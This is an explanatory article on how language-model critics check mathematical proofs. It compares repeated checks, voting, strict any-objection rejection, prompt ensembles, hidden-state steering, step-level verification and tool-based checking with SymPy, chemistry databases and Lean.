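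The team then tried to get the same gain by repeating short checks. They had gpt-oss-20B write 32 short checks of each solution, randomly drew 4 to 16 of them, and took a majority vote on every step. The score barely changed, however many votes they counted. They suggest that a critic has to work through a solution in order, so spending more time on each step helps more than repeating short checks.

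Another explanation is that a majority vote makes the critic's more common verdict more likely to be the final one, so voting helps with errors the critic usually catches and hurts with those it usually misses. If a short check catches a particular error 70% of the time, the majority of 15 independent checks will catch it about 95% of the time. For an error that a short check catches 30% of the time, the majority's rate falls to about 5%.

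In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation. They had Qwen3-8B look for the first wrong step in the same olympiad solutions. Taking the most common answer from eight attempts removed occasional false alarms, raising the share of valid solutions the model accepted from 78.6% to 92.1%, but the share of flawed solutions in which it found the error rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

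### Accepting a proof only if every check accepts it

*Pessimistic verification* replaces the vote with a stricter rule that runs the critic several times and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that this suits proofs because only a few checks may catch a subtle error, and one well-explained objection should outweigh many approvals. The rule works only if the critic seldom invents errors, since a single invented error is enough to reject a valid proof.

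Suppose one check has catch rate *c* and valid-acceptance rate *a*, and that the checks make their mistakes independently. A flawed proof passes *n* checks only if all of them miss the error, and a valid proof passes only if all of them accept it:

> Catch rate after *n* checks = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ
>
> Valid-acceptance rate after *n* checks = *a*ⁿ

Kong and colleagues used eight checks in the system that grades proofs for AdvancedMathBench. With the rates of their trained critic, the formulas give:

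> Catch rate: 1 − 0.23⁸ = 99.999%
>
> Valid-acceptance rate: 0.814⁸ = 19.3%

The measured rates were nowhere near these:

| | One check | Eight independent checks (calculated) | Eight checks (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 77.0% | almost 100% | 85.0% |
| Valid-acceptance rate | 81.4% | 19.3% | 79.4% |

Seven extra checks raised balanced F1 from 79.1 to 82.1 on a test of 94 proofs. If about half the proofs were flawed, the extra checks caught roughly four more flawed proofs and rejected one more valid one.

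The eight checks were clearly far from independent. In the table, a single check misses 23% of flawed proofs, and 15% get past all eight, so when one check misses a flawed proof, the other seven also miss it about 65% of the time. If the checks were independent, that would almost never happen. The pattern is similar for valid proofs. A single check rejects 18.6% of them, and at least one of the eight rejects 20.6%. If the single-check rate is typical of all eight, a valid proof that gets any rejection gets about seven on average.

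Running the same critic again thus mostly produces the same judgement, because the critic tends to miss the same errors and raise the same objections. This limits what repetition can gain, but it also kept the strict rule from rejecting too many valid proofs. If the critic's mistakes had been independent across runs, the rule would have rejected four valid proofs in five.

Running many more checks would help only with errors the critic detects occasionally. If it detects a particular error in one check out of 50, eight checks will catch that error about 15% of the time and 64 checks about 73% of the time. The number of model calls also grows quickly. Huang and colleagues estimate that systems running 64 checks on each of many candidate proofs need at least thousands of calls to solve one olympiad problem.

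### Checking smaller pieces

One way to vary repeated checks is to focus each on a different part of the proof. In the version that worked best for Huang and colleagues, the critic first checks the whole proof. If it finds no errors, it checks each half, then each quarter, for at most seven checks in all. Obvious errors end the process early, so the critic uses the extra compute needed for close reading only on proofs that pass the earlier checks.

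Checking each proof repeatedly and rejecting it after any single objection raised the share of flawed proofs GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 81.6% on a set of 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs. It also lowered the share of valid proofs the model accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%. The method gave more improvement per token than a higher reasoning setting, so repeated checks can compete with longer reasoning, provided the outcome isn't decided by vote.

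The fall in valid acceptance may be partly an illusion. The team read a sample of the objections that critics had made to proofs that experts had labelled valid:

| Critic | Critical error or hard-to-fill gap | Minor, fixable fault | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's objections pointed to critical errors that the experts had overlooked. If those 20 cases were typical, its true valid-acceptance rate would be about 92% instead of 85%. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were baseless, so a rule that accepts every objection works poorly with such a critic. The method's developers did this review themselves and knew what each critic had objected to, so an independent review might find fewer critical errors.

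They also tested whether better checking leads to better proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them until its own checks accepted them. The researchers marked the results out of 42:

| Method | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressively smaller pieces | 22 | 985,000 |

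Checking smaller pieces worked better than repeating the same check, and it cost less. But this result comes from one run on six problems, and both kinds of checking lowered the score on problem 5 from 6 points to 4.

### Asking different questions about one proof

Changing the instructions is another way to vary the checks. Naik and colleagues found that small open models came within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy but were up to 25% worse in *self-consistency*, the share of proofs on which three repeated checks give the same verdict.

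To test whether the small models lacked the ability to find the errors or just needed better prompts, the team had an AI coding agent write prompts for gpt-oss-120B and revise them using 140 flawed olympiad proofs. The agent produced 12 prompts, and for 137 of the proofs, at least one of these prompts led the model to the real error. One prompt told the critic to look for inferences that don't follow, and another told it to try to disprove each lemma with a small counterexample. A third told it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. Critics tend to fill gaps in a proof without mentioning them, and this third prompt requires them to report what they filled in.

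No single prompt came close to this, and the strictest caught 108 errors. The model could therefore recognise most of the errors it had been missing, at least on the proofs used to develop the prompts. GPT-5 Mini wrote the error descriptions with a correct proof to consult, and the researchers inspected only 15 of those descriptions.

These prompts were too strict for ordinary use. Some rejected more than a third of valid proofs, so the agent then searched for a balanced set. The final *prompt ensemble* makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. It improved the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and their self-consistency by up to 15.9%. On one collection of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B's self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, a slightly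 larger gain than the stated maximum. The prompts were developed on gpt-oss-120B alone, so the gains for other models suggest that the prompts aren't tailored to one model.

The team also ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favourable voting threshold afterwards, but this did worse than the ensemble on both measures. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The ensemble's benefit seems to come from separate readings with different aims, which fits the AdvancedMathBench result that a critic given the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes.

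With the ensemble, gpt-oss-120B caught about 86% of the flawed proofs in the largest collection and accepted about 86% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 caught about 95% of the flawed proofs with a single call, so the ensemble narrows the gap in error detection but does not close it. The collection includes the 200 proofs used in the first search, which may inflate the ensemble's scores.

### Adjusting strictness inside the model

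Zhou and colleagues changed how strict a critic was without changing its prompt or retraining it. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers suspected that a critic's inclination to accept or reject a step is already present in the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the critic discusses that step.

They tested this as follows:

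1. They had a critic write 16 critiques of each of 500 flawed solutions and kept the solutions for which it sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything.
2. They averaged the hidden states just before the paragraphs that correctly rejected the wrong step, and did the same for the paragraphs that wrongly approved it.
3. They subtracted one average from the other to get a "stricter" direction, and used valid solutions to get a "more lenient" one.
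4. While the critic judged new solutions, they added one of these directions to its hidden state at every paragraph break.

On competition problems, the most effective "stricter" setting cut Qwen3-8B's missed errors by a third, and the most effective "more lenient" setting cut its wrong rejections by more than half. The adjustment changed the critique's content as well as its verdict. In one case, the unadjusted critic approved a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, while the adjusted critic worked out the correct result, x + 59.

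This is some evidence that critics lean towards a verdict before they write the analysis. It doesn't prove that the unadjusted critic's verdict was already fixed, because a strong enough adjustment could also change a verdict that was still open.

Applying one direction everywhere led to the usual trade-off, in which a stricter critic caught more errors but accepted fewer valid solutions. The team's full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a small extra network to estimate from the critic's hidden states whether the solution is right. The method makes the critic stricter if the solution looks wrong and, in one version, more lenient if it looks right. On *Hard2Verify*, this raised a fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter critic's score for finding the first error from 41.5 to 51.1. A majority vote over eight attempts reached only 42.7 and used about six times as much computation.

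Even then, the critic found the first error in only 37.3% of the flawed solutions. The method also needs access to hidden states, which companies don't offer for their closed models. And if the extra network rates a flawed proof as likely to be correct, the critic may check it less strictly, although such proofs most need strict checking.

### A strict checker for research proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a checker that splits a proof into steps and writes out each one in more detail, rather than only looking for faults. For every step, it lists the facts taken from the proof itself, any outside theorems, and the routine background. It can mark a step as verified only if it has proved each outside theorem or found a precise source for it, and has confirmed that the theorem's conditions hold. If a step appears wrong, the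 checker must investigate again before rejecting the proof. It accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects it after five rounds without progress.

Sun tested this with models from the GPT-5.4 generation on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research problems. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step.

| Checker | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
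|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole proof | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Same model as the strict checker, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step checker | 10 | 8 |

*Averages over three runs.*

The strict checker caught a flawed proof that all the simpler methods had accepted. The proof contained false claims about an unfamiliar subject, written in a convincingly formal style, and the checker exposed them by requiring a source.

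The three valid proofs it rejected all relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts in the area assume are positive, although the condition given in the problem allows them to be zero. The third assumed that a certain group was linear, as is customary in its field. Whether these omissions count as mistakes depends on the labelling rule. A strict annotator might have marked them as errors, and an author could fix each with one sentence.

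The test is too small to show that the strict checker is better. Both it and the much simpler sentence-by-sentence method judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. A checker that missed one flawed proof in five would still catch ten out of ten flawed proofs about 11% of the time. The problems and discussions of them are also public. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned the source, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked once to find flaws. Sun suspects it may have seen related material in training.

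### What outside tools can check

All these methods still depend on a language model to recognise the error. Other software can settle some questions without that judgement, but each tool covers only certain kinds of error:

| Tool | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algebra | Wrong algebra, derivatives and integrals | A correct calculation of the wrong quantity |
| Scientific databases | Wrong formulas and recorded properties | Bad reasoning from correct facts |
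| Lean | Any invalid inference in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a critic access to SymPy, a program that does algebra and calculus with symbols. For each calculation in a solution, the critic wrote a short script and compared the result with the solver's. In a cosmology problem, this exposed an integral that was wrong by a factor of σ.

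The team measured how well the method picked the right answer from 50 attempts, not how many errors it caught. On the 11 hardest problems in TPBench, a set of theoretical physics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro got these results:

| Way of choosing the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 29.3% |
| Critic without tools | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 36.4% |
| Critic with SymPy | 54.5% |
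| Perfect choice | 63.6% |

The SymPy critic beat the most common answer by two problems, but on 14 slightly easier problems it did worse by one. It also worked step by step, while the critic without tools gave only an overall verdict, so some of its advantage over that critic may come from closer reading.

SymPy handles polynomials, derivatives and standard integrals well, but only partly handles approximations and limits. It can't do the general tensor calculations of relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The critic sometimes marked down correct steps because it couldn't verify them. In the rectangle example, SymPy would confirm that 2 × (3 + 6) is 18, but someone still has to notice that this is the perimeter.

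Chemistry has large databases of accepted facts. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a checker that finds claims such as molecular formulas in a model's answer and compares them with database records and simple physical rules. If a claim fails, the model gets the correct value and answers again. Across 528 prompts and four models, this cut the error rate among the formulas the models gave from 22% to 4%.

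The team's formula for the remaining error shows where such a system succeeds or fails:

> Error afterwards = *e* × (1 − *d* × *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

Here *e* is the original error rate, *d* is the share of wrong claims the checker flags, and *r* is the share of those the model corrects. The last term covers the harm from false alarms, where *f* is the share of correct claims the checker flags and *b* is the share of those the model makes wrong. For molecular formulas, *e* was 0.22, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97. Without the harm term, the formula gives an error rate of 4.5%, close to the measured 4%.

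Models repaired at least 80% of flagged errors for every kind of claim, so the drop in the error rate depended mostly on how many errors the checker flagged. For formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is, the checker flagged only 19% of wrong values, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. When models criticised their own answers without a database, they corrected 35 wrong formation energies but made 55 right ones wrong.

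A checker can also flag correct answers as errors when its database contains the wrong kind of data. The team's reference for band gaps, an electrical property of materials, contained calculated values that are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones. Of the 116 answers the checker flagged, 107 were correct measured values. The same problem arises when a critic is given a false reference answer.

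Correct facts don't guarantee a correct conclusion. On 52 tasks that required a further calculation or comparison, checking only the underlying facts left accuracy about the same, at 80% compared with 83%. When the checker also computed the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

### Whether formal proof makes critics unnecessary

Lean gives the strongest guarantee of the three tools because it checks every inference in a formal proof. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that it is therefore a mistake to build tests like *QEDBENCH*, which measure how well models grade proofs written in ordinary language. Once someone has translated a theorem into Lean, an AI agent can search for a proof and Lean can check it, so the judge only has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

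That job matters because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the problem is to find every real number x for which x² = 3x, someone might formalise the claimed answer, x = 3, as "if x = 3, then x² = 3x". Lean would accept a proof of this, although the statement doesn't rule out other solutions. If the formal statement were "x² = 3x exactly when x = 3", no proof would pass, because 0 is also a solution. In June 2026 Miranda judged that agents mostly could not yet write formal statements that covered everything required.

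The main reply is that much mathematics isn't in Lean. Sun points out that formal proofs depend on libraries of definitions and theorems that people maintain by hand, and that these don't yet cover many advanced subjects. Translation also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues cite a system that needs, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens per Putnam competition problem.

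A critic checks the written argument, but a formal proof may also show only that the theorem is true. If an agent proves the theorem in Lean by a new route, the original argument may still be wrong. This matters to a teacher marking a student's proof or a researcher who wants to reuse the argument elsewhere, though not to someone who only needs the result.

Huang and colleagues note that some systems built on formal provers have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite a June 2025 comparison in which formal provers were well behind models that write proofs in ordinary language, though that gap may have narrowed since. A proof that nobody has formalised still needs a reader who can follow the written argument.
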